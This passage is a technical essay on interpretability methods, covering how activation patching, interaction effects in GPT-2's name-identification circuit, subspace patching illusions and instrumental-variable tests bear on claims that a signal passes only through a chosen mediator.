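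| How the two routes combine | Effect of the bypass when the mediator is 0 | Effect of the bypass when the mediator is 1 | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND: both needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER: effects add up | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising recovers every part of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while denoising recovers every part of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss backups.

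### How large the interactions are in GPT-2

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to activation patching. It treats the choice between a clean and a corrupted prompt as the instrument, one component as the mediator, and everything else that feeds into the residual stream at that point as the bypass. Denoising a component then measures its pure indirect effect, while noising measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. In the toy network with all three terms, if z = 1 is the clean input, denoising h gives 6 and noising it gives 7.

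Without interaction, the two methods would rank components in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings of attention heads on the Mary and John task, using corrupted prompts with the same sentence template and unrelated names. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The direction of patching therefore strongly affects which heads a researcher considers important.

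#### Individual heads

The results for five heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, show how the rankings differ. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Interaction | Effect of noising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
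| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Copying L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Copying its corrupted output into a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth, because the head matters much less when the rest of the model is running on the clean input. L9H6 drops from 2nd to 142nd of 144 heads, and the model does slightly better when its clean output is replaced with the corrupted one.

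The S-inhibition head L8H6 shows the opposite pattern, ranking 133rd under denoising and 1st under noising. This is probably because the corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John. Restoring a signal that steers the name movers away from John can't help much when there is no "Mary" for them to copy.

The pure indirect effect also varies widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

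#### Groups of components

Interactions between groups can be large enough to reverse the effect of a bypass. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads. Replacing all the outputs lowered the logit difference less than replacing the circuit's alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had reported a similar result for connections between components, both on this task and on completing a range of years.

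The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so they help in the first case and hurt in the second. A researcher testing the claim that attention heads affect this task only through the circuit would find a substantial effect through the other heads in either case, but the average of the two signed effects is only 0.18.

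Testing components one at a time can also underestimate their combined effect. On the task with ranges of years, ablating MLP 1 lowers the model's score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. Gong and colleagues found a bigger gap for the name movers and backups. Ablating eleven of these heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while their separate effects add up to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects, so removing many heads at once doesn't by itself explain the gap.

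*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which separates cooperation from redundancy. Among ten heads from the Mary and John circuit, induction and S-inhibition heads cooperated most strongly, while duplicate token heads and induction heads were the most redundant. Three heads, including L9H9, had little effect when ablated alone but a larger effect when ablated in pairs.

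A single score per head doesn't show which heads interact. The four backup heads that behave much like name movers all have a negative interaction score, but three of them have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so the negative scores don't establish that these heads take over when the name movers fail. The effect of L11H2 changes the most. It lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 after the name movers are ablated, even though its own interaction score is close to zero.

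One pairwise result bears on the claim that the S-inhibition heads act only through the name movers' queries. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated L8H6, the harm done by each negative name mover fell by about half, from 1.25 to 0.62 for one and from 0.83 to 0.41 for the other. The negative heads may read the S-inhibition signal directly, bypassing the name movers' queries. Or they may be responding to the name movers, which promote "Mary" less strongly without that signal, in which case the effect still passes through those queries. Repeating the experiment with the queries held fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

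Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. A method that works well on compiled models may therefore do much worse on trained ones.

### Why close prompts hide interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on how large the interaction can be:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_X‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C

Here δ_X is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the rest of the residual stream. The double bars give a vector's length. C is the greatest curvature, within the region bounded by the four runs, of the function that turns the residual stream into the logit difference. Curvature measures how quickly the effect of a small change to the stream varies as the stream moves.

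In the toy network, the effect of h on Y grows by a constant 0.5 for each unit of z, so the interaction is 2 · 1 · 0.5 = 1, as before. The interaction would be zero if either the mediator or the bypass stayed the same, or if Y were linear in h and z.

The interaction depends on the product of the two changes, so it shrinks faster than the other effects as the prompts become more similar. Suppose z moves from 0 to 0.1 instead of 1, so that h moves from 0 to 0.2. The pure indirect effect is then 0.6, the pure direct effect is 0.1 and the interaction is 0.01. The interaction falls from 12.5% of the total effect to 1.4%.

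For the gated network Y = 3h + 0.5hz, this can change the test result. Over the full range, the bypass accounts for 14% of the total effect when h is held at its higher value, which fails a test with a 5% tolerance. Over the short range, it accounts for 0.01 out of 0.61, or 1.6%, which passes. This result is correct for the two close prompts, but it doesn't support a claim about the whole task.

The same thing happens in GPT-2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction shrank sharply and the two rankings nearly matched when the corrupted prompts replaced only selected tokens with similar ones. But all four induction heads then dropped out of the top 26, including L5H5, which had ranked second under noising when the corrupted prompts used unrelated names. Those prompts contain no repeated name, so they reveal the heads that detect repetition.

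Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when exploring what individual components do, and a wide range of differences when confirming a hypothesis. A test of exclusion is meant to confirm a hypothesis, so it needs the wider range. But a wider range also makes the two mismatched runs less natural, so some of the interaction may be an artefact of the patching.

### Is interaction a nuisance?

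Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that choosing the patching direction that excludes the interaction only changes which heads get missed. Noising includes the interaction and pushes the four backups that resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 down to 15–128. Denoising excludes it and drops eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads from the top 26. They prefer to treat the interaction as information, since its sign and size can show that a head's effect depends on the prompt, or that two groups of heads depend on each other.

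They take this view from Ikram and VanderWeele, who argue that epidemiologists too often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance when it may correspond to a real biological process, such as damage that heals once its cause is gone. This argument is convincing when the goal is to describe a mechanism, because reporting only that L9H9 has an effect of 0.294 would describe poorly what the head does.

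However, any interaction between the instrument and the mediator violates the exclusion restriction. A violation can also occur without an interaction, as in the original toy network, Y = 3h + z, where z affects Y through a path that bypasses h.

The interactions in GPT-2 are therefore a reason to be cautious about exclusion claims, but they don't measure how badly any particular claim fails. L9H9's interaction of −2.281 involves everything else in the model that differs between two prompts. To test the claim about the S-inhibition heads, a researcher would make their output the instrument and the name movers' queries the mediator, run all four combinations, and compare the larger of the two controlled direct effects with the tolerance. In the toy network with all three terms, these effects are 1 and 2 out of a total of 8, so the claim would pass a 20% tolerance with h held at 0 but fail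 it with h held at 2.

This is also much less work than explaining the interactions in full. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million groups of two or more, and each group could have its own interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that an exact search is infeasible for today's models. A researcher testing one exclusion claim can treat all the bypasses as a single route, and needs to separate them only to find out why the test failed.

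In Macar and colleagues' experiment on concept injection, the model detected 39.5% of injections normally and 10.1% with the gates held at their no-injection values. It never reported a thought when there was no injection and the gates were left unchanged. The experiment lacks the fourth run, in which there is no injection but the gates take the values an injection would give them. That run would show whether the effects of the two routes depend on each other. If the model reported a thought in 29.4% of such trials, there would be no interaction, and the bypass would add 10.1 percentage points in either state of the gates. If it did so in only 5%, the interaction would be 24.4 points, and the bypass would add 34.5 points with the gates in their injected state.

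## How the choice of mediator changes the answer

To test the exclusion restriction, a researcher has to hold the mediator fixed, so the result depends on what counts as the mediator. In the Mary and John sentence, the S-inhibition heads write a signal at the last token. It might pass through any of these:

| Mediator | What the researcher holds fixed | Does exclusion hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 768 numbers at each of 14 positions | Yes, by construction |
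| One name mover's query | 64 numbers | No, if the other two name movers also respond to the signal |
| One direction in the residual stream | One number at the last position | Depends on what the other 767 dimensions carry |
| The feature "John has occurred twice" | Unclear | No definite answer until someone says how to set the feature |

In the last row, a researcher could set the feature by replacing some heads' outputs, adding a vector to the residual stream or changing a few neurons. Each method may give a different logit difference, but the definition of exclusion requires Y(z, x) to be a single number. The claim that concept injection works only through recognition has the same problem.

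### One direction among 768

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's activations, so researchers often patch a single direction. If a is the activation in the current run, a′ is the activation in the other run and v is a direction of length 1, then

patched activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a)v

Patching along a direction v changes the activation's component along v and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. If v is a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream, the input's effect could bypass v through any of the other 767 dimensions of the same vector.

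Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a direction that carries the main part of the S-inhibition signal, which is whether the repeated name came first or second. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect, in this case making the model prefer the wrong name. They then tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

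In the residual stream after layer 8, patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7% of its original size, while patching the whole vector at that position lowered it by only 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

Together, the two figures provide a rough complement test, although Makelov and colleagues do not use them that way. With the direction held at its new value, changing the other 767 dimensions restores 17.1 points of the logit difference. The effect that bypasses the direction is therefore about 14% of the size of the total effect and has the opposite sign.

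Another of their results suggests that up to about a tenth of the signal's effect bypasses the name movers' queries. They split the direction into two parts, one of which the three name movers' query matrices map to zero. Patching that part alone still lowered the logit difference by 13.9%. Some of this drop may come from the signal reaching a layer 10 name mover's query after layer 9 has processed it, but the rest must come from other components.

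### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching a direction can produce the expected effect even when the model does not normally use that direction. This happens most easily inside an MLP. GPT-2 small's MLPs expand their input into 3,072 neuron activations, then multiply these by an output matrix W to get 768 numbers. W therefore maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, and changes within that subspace have no effect on the layer's output.

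Take two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other:

- u is disconnected: its value differs between the two prompts, but Wu = 0.
- d is dormant: its value is the same on both prompts, but changing it would affect the output.

Now patch along v = (u + d)/√2. Because d has the same value in both runs, the difference along v comes entirely from u:

v · a′ − v · a = (u · a′ − u · a)/√2

The patch adds this amount of v to the activation. W erases the u part and keeps the d part, so

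change in the MLP's output = ½(u · a′ − u · a)Wd

Patching u alone would change nothing because W erases it, and patching d alone would change nothing because it has the same value in both runs. Patching their sum activates d because u differs between the runs.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

Y = 2h₂ + h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

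| What the researcher patches | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch has the same effect as patching h₃, even though it never touches h₃.

This direction would even pass a complement test. If x = 5 and the value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is held at its value for x = 1, the hidden values become (3, −2, 5), so Y = −4 + 5 = 1, the same as when x = 1. This holds for any other pair of inputs, so the controlled direct effect is zero everywhere. But it is zero only because the intervention has pushed h₂ to −2, which cancels most of h₃'s contribution to Y. A null complement test therefore does not show that the signal normally runs through the chosen mediator. The researcher must also check that holding the mediator fixed has not activated a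 dormant pathway.

#### The experiment on names

The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a natural place to look for the illusion. It lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues searched its neuron activations for a direction in the same way as before:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
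| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that W responds to | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that W erases | 0% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

As in the toy network, patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation does not (it even raises the logit difference slightly). Removing the part that W erases eliminates most of the effect. The part that W does not erase varies slightly between prompts, so it is only approximately dormant.

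Their most convincing check used an MLP with random weights. They still found a direction there, and patching it had an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore little evidence of what this layer learned in training.

Makelov and colleagues consider directions in the residual stream safer to patch than directions in an MLP's neurons, because signals can bypass the neurons through the residual stream. No earlier component can send a signal around a patch to the residual stream at the same position.

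#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that finding such directions reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

They also argue that the test for the illusion would reject h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only that part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

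But this calculation leaves the part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching, which gives an output of 5 and preserves the whole effect. Wu and colleagues mistakenly write in a footnote that rescaling would make the drop larger. The toy network doesn't show that the test works, however, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. This happens because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, here (0, 2, 1).

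Their complaint about the size of the effect is stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything, since they report about 85% in their own work on another model. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure drops by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer in this circuit, so three with an effect of this size would together change it. The logit measure is the relevant one for the exclusion restriction, because a bypass violates the restriction whether or not it changes the model's answer.

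Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues reply that the search used only one pair of facts at a time, so it could simply have fitted the direction to produce the other answer. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which tested the direction on new names and templates.

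The two groups agree on more than their exchange suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and found the same contrast: a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for a direction in the MLP. Both groups conclude that the MLP carries little information about the order of the names. The warning from Makelov and colleagues therefore still applies to claims about which route the model normally uses, whatever the effect is called.

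Wu and colleagues also show that a single head can be a poor mediator. No direction in any one layer 8 head switched any answers, and the two S-inhibition heads in that layer together switched less than 20% of them. In layer 9, the strongest name mover alone also scored 0% as a carrier of the right name, and the researchers needed up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads to match the whole attention block. These scores don't count changes too small to switch an answer, but they suggest that much of the signal travels outside any one head.

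### When the mediator is a bundle

Even without a dormant direction, a mediator can combine parts that affect the outcome differently. Economists have this problem with variables such as years of education, which add up many kinds of schooling. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask what an instrumental-variable estimate means in such cases.

One of their examples has a total A made of two parts that the researcher cannot see separately:

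A = A₁ + A₂

Y = A₁ + 2A₂ + other causes

The instrument raises each part by 1. It therefore raises A by 2 and Y by 3, and the ratio estimates the effect of one unit of A as 1.5. But the true effect depends on how someone adds that unit:

| Change in A₁ | Change in A₂ | Change in A | Change in Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

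In general, let αⱼ be the weight of part j in the total, βⱼ its effect on Y and δⱼ the instrument's effect on it. The ratio is then

Σ βⱼδⱼ / Σ αⱼδⱼ

Tsao and colleagues identify two main conditions under which this equals the effect of raising A by one unit:

1. Proportional aggregation: βⱼ = ταⱼ for every part, with the same τ. Each part then affects Y in proportion to its weight in A, and it doesn't matter how someone spreads the change.
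2. An instrument-tuned intervention: whoever changes A spreads the change among the parts in the same proportions as the instrument did.

The first would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises wages as much as an extra year of high school. The second would require either a remarkable coincidence or detailed knowledge of the parts. A mixture of the two also works, and errors can cancel by chance.

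The instrument in the example affects Y only through A₁ and A₂, so exclusion holds for the pair. It generally fails for their total, because the instrument also affects how a given total is split between A₁ and A₂. Tsao and colleagues prove that in a linear model with normally distributed noise, a researcher who sees only the total can't tell this situation from one in which the instrument affects Y directly.

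#### An activation vector as a bundle

Tsao and colleagues do not discuss neural networks, but their argument also applies if the total is a probe's reading of the residual stream. Let the reading be w · r, where r is the residual stream vector, and let g be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to r. A small change Δ in r raises the reading by w · Δ and the logit difference by about g · Δ. Many different changes raise the reading by the same amount but can have widely different effects on the logit difference.

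Proportional aggregation then requires g = τw, meaning that the later layers respond only to the direction that the probe measures. In a related comparison, Makelov and colleagues found only an approximate match, even in a successful case. The direction they found in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Identical directions would score 1 and random ones about 0.03.

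An instrument-tuned intervention is far easier in a transformer than in economics. The researcher can change the instrument, save the resulting change in r and add exactly that change to another run. However, this measures the effect of the whole change in r, including components orthogonal to the probe's direction, so it can show that r mediates the effect but not that the probe's direction does.

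### Activations that never occur naturally

Patching one direction also combines part of one natural activation with the rest of another, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is nearly unavoidable. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. With enough patches, the same happens for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The researchers also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

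Some of these are harmless. If later layers ignore the unnatural part of an activation, the output is the same as without it. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which the unnatural part changes the answer. The network assigns an input to class A when its score is positive. One hidden unit that feeds the score is

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The unit is zero on every natural example of either class. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One natural B example, (0, 0, 1, 0), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is now 0.5, and it alone makes the score positive. The experiment seems to confirm that the difference vector represents the class, but for this example the intervention works only through a unit that natural examples never activate.

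The side effects may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces the expected answer, A, as long as another input stays below 0.75. When that input reaches 0.75, the answer switches to a third class, C. Without the patch, the switch would happen only when the input reached 1.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained the patching direction to keep patched activations close to the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of their distance from natural activations, from 0.032 to 0.007, without reducing accuracy, and it worked better on classes left out of training. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, mild use of the method reduced the distance and kept accuracy about the same. But they warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating hidden routes without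 eliminating it. The method also can't fully fix a test of exclusion, because such a test relies on mismatched runs.

### Overlapping features

Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually contains far more directions than the activation has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. If two features have directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, raising the first by δ changes the value measured along the second by δ(f₁ · f₂). Anything that responds to this change in the second feature becomes a bypass around the first.

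Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove that in a simplified linear model, the average side effect of changing one feature has an upper bound. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention is proportional to

δ² × (average sum of squared overlaps with the other features)

They then trained autoencoders with a penalty on overlap, inserted them halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and retrained the model around them. Its accuracy on school maths problems did not fall significantly. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still reached the right answer, 624.

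Small overlaps between features can still add up. The dictionary has 65,536 features, while Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, a mathematical limit, implies that each feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least 27 on average, even if a typical overlap is only 0.02. Few features are active at once, so the practical effect may be much smaller, but no penalty can remove the overlap completely. The retraining also changes the model, so a successful test of exclusion would apply to the retrained model and not necessarily to the original.

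### Several mediators can pass the same tests

In the toy network that copies its input, both h₃ and the illusory direction satisfy the exclusion restriction under patching. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows how common such ties can be by listing the possible explanations of very small networks.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

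They also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and then searching the intact network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when patched. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

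Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, so large language models may also have fewer. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who claims the problem disappears at scale would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that experiments identify only an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Their analogy is two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same until tested with a magnet. Activation patching, for example, can't show that a component is necessary or unique. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about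 half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

They are more pessimistic than necessary about claims such as "without this component, the output on this prompt would have been different", which they say need a causal model specifying what stays fixed. For a head in a transformer, the network itself is that model, and a researcher can specify the intervention and run it. Their argument is stronger for features such as "honesty", where nobody has a complete definition of what to remove.

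### Accepting a mediator because it is useful

One response is to stop looking for the true mediator. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, even if other explanations would work too. They see this as one of the arguments in Wu and colleagues' reply, and think the dispute disappears once both sides say what their explanations are for. Nanda and colleagues (2025) similarly argue for judging interpretability by performance on well-chosen practical tasks.

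Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task matters only if it carries over to other tasks, and that this depends on whether the method found something that stays relevant. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

Which view is right depends on how the direction is used. Someone who wants to steer the toy network can patch the illusory direction and get the desired output every time, so its artificial route does no harm. But someone who uses the same direction to monitor the network would miss a fault that sets h₃ to zero. The output would fall to zero, while the value along the illusory direction would stay the same because it depends only on h₁ and h₂.

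## Tests and bounds from instrumental-variable research

The tests above require researchers to set the mediator, but sometimes they can only observe it. For example, a probe might track whether a model has recognised an injected thought, even though nobody knows how to switch that recognition on or off. Researchers can then set the instrument and record the mediator and the outcome, much like an economist studying a lottery. Economists and statisticians have developed several ways to look for violations of the exclusion restriction in such data, and to limit the resulting error when it fails.

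### Discrete mediators

Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, derived a condition that discrete data must meet if Z is independent of the confounders and affects Y only through X. For every value x of the mediator,

Σ_y max_z P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) ≤ 1

This is the instrumental inequality. Applying it means finding, for each possible outcome y, the highest probability of x and y occurring together under any setting of Z, then adding up these probabilities.

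Suppose a researcher injects a vector (Z = 1) or nothing (Z = 0) at random on many prompts, and records whether a probe detects recognition (X) and whether the model answers "yes" (Y):

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X = 0, Y = 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For x = 0 the sum is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, which is above the limit of 1. Under the exclusion restriction, each prompt has only one answer when X is 0, whatever Z is. The first column implies that this answer is "no" for at least 70% of prompts, and the second implies that it is "yes" for at least 60%. These groups cannot overlap under the restriction, but they add up to more than 100% of prompts, so the restriction must be false. At least 30% of the prompts have X = 0 under both settings of Z and still switch from "no" to "yes".

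In other studies, a violation could also mean that Z is confounded. Pearl points out that randomising Z rules out confounding, so a direct effect is the only remaining explanation.

The inequality detects only large violations. An injection that always triggers recognition, when recognition never happens without it, is ideal in terms of relevance. But in that case no leak, however large, can push the sum above 1, so the test cannot detect it.

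A sharper test is possible if changing Z from 0 to 1 never changes X from 1 to 0 on any prompt, an assumption called monotonicity. Every prompt with X = 0 at Z = 1 then also has X = 0 at Z = 0, and under exclusion it gives the same answer both times. The share of prompts with X = 0 and Y = 1 therefore cannot be higher at Z = 1 than at Z = 0. If that share rose from 10% at Z = 0 to 30% at Z = 1, the instrument would fail this test, even though it might satisfy the original inequality. Kitagawa (2015), in *A Test for Instrument Validity*, developed a statistical test from such conditions and showed that they are the strongest available for a binary treatment. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, report that such tests have had little influence on applied work.

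In *Testing Mechanisms*, Kwon and Roth (2024) use the same tools to test whether a treatment affects an outcome only through a particular mechanism, a question much closer to interpretability. One of their examples is an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimate how open other men are to women working outside the home. Men who learned what the others thought became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and over the next five months their wives applied for more jobs.

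Kwon and Roth reject the claim that the sign-ups explain the whole effect. Among couples who would not have used the service either way, the information led at least 11% of the wives to apply for jobs. In a second example, therapy for new mothers improved their economic outcomes. The data ruled out that either the presence of a grandmother or a better relationship with the husband was the only mechanism, but not that the two together explained the whole effect. Kwon and Roth note that this does not show that there are no other mechanisms.

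Researchers with access to a network mostly do not need these inequalities, even if they cannot set the mediator. An economist sees each person under only one value of Z, and so has to infer from percentages that some people's outcomes changed while their mediator did not. A researcher with a network can run the same prompt under both values and look directly for prompts where Y changes but X does not, without assuming monotonicity. Finding none would not confirm exclusion, because Z could still affect Y directly on the prompts where X changes.

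### Continuous mediators

Activations are continuous, which removes the basis for these tests. The instrumental inequality works because X must stay the same on some prompts. If X is continuous, Z might have changed it at least slightly on every prompt, and then X could account for any change in Y. Pearl conjectured that when X is continuous, any data are compatible with a valid instrument.

Gunsilius (2018) proved the conjecture in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*. Without further assumptions, no test's chance of flagging an invalid instrument exceeds its false-alarm rate, even with infinite data.

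The toy network with h = 2z and Y = 3h + z shows the problem. Since z always equals h/2, the output can also be written as

Y = 3h + h/2 = 3.5h

Records of z, h and Y therefore cannot distinguish this network from one with no bypass in which each unit of h adds 3.5. Running the same prompt with many values of z does not help, because each value produces a different h.

Dividing the mediator's values into "active" and "inactive" makes the inequality usable again but can cause false alarms. If h rises from 2 to 4 and both values count as active, Y changes while the mediator appears to stay the same, even in a network without a bypass.

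Gunsilius also shows that testing is possible in theory under fairly weak assumptions. If X depends continuously on Z, and Y on X, then a jump in X or Y as z changes smoothly would show that the instrument is invalid. Gunsilius expects practical tests of this kind to have little power. They would be especially weak in a transformer, where the bypass is normally also a continuous function of z, so it would not cause a jump.

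Stronger assumptions allow a more useful test. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models*, assume that the confounders simply add to the outcome instead of changing the effect of X. Their procedure is:

1. Estimate the effect of X on Y as if Z were a valid instrument.
2. Subtract the estimated effect from Y.
3. Check whether the remainder is independent of Z. If it isn't, reject the instrument.

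Whether the test detects a leak from z to Y can depend on the leak's form. With the confounder u from earlier, h = 2z + u and Y = 3h + z + 5u, which simplifies to Y = 3.5h + 4.5u. The test estimates the effect of h as 3.5, and the remainder, 4.5u, is independent of z, so the invalid instrument passes. If the leak were z² instead of z, the remainder would be (5 − z)u − u²/4 plus a constant. The test could detect this leak because the remainder's spread depends on z.

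Guo and colleagues prove that a leak goes undetected whenever it is a linear function of the instrument's effect on the mediator. A rejection is also ambiguous in a transformer. The effect of X may well depend on the rest of the prompt, so the test could reject a valid instrument because the additive model is wrong. A complement test avoids both problems if the researcher can hold the mediator fixed.

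### The bias from a leak

The formula given earlier for the bias in the toy network's ratio also holds when other causes affect X and Y, as long as the instrument is independent of them. Let β be the true effect of X on Y, γ the effect of the instrument on X (the first stage) and π its direct effect on Y (the leak):

X = γZ + other causes

Y = βX + πZ + other causes

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that one unit of Z changes Y by βγ + π in total. The instrumental-variable estimate divides this by γ:

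ratio = (βγ + π)/γ = β + π/γ

In the toy network, the ratio is 3 + 1/2 = 3.5.

The researcher can measure the total effect, 7, and the first stage, 2, but these give one equation with two unknowns, β and π. Adding instruments does not by itself solve the problem. Yao and colleagues explain that each instrument adds an equation but also another unknown leak, so p instruments give p equations with p + 1 unknowns.

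A researcher who can set h directly can measure β and work out the leak from it.

### Comparing several instruments

Overidentification tests compare estimates of a mediator's effect from several instruments. If all the instruments are valid, and a unit change in the mediator has the same effect whichever instrument causes it, the estimates should agree apart from sampling error. The standard version, the Sargan–Hansen test, estimates one effect from all the instruments together, subtracts the mediator's estimated contribution from the outcome, and checks whether the instruments predict the remainder.

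Suppose a researcher has three upstream activations that move a mediator whose true effect is 3:

| Upstream activation | First stage | Leak | Total effect on Y | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A and B disagree, which shows that something is wrong but not which estimate to trust. A and C are both invalid, but comparing them doesn't reveal this because they give the same wrong answer.

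#### Why invalid instruments might agree

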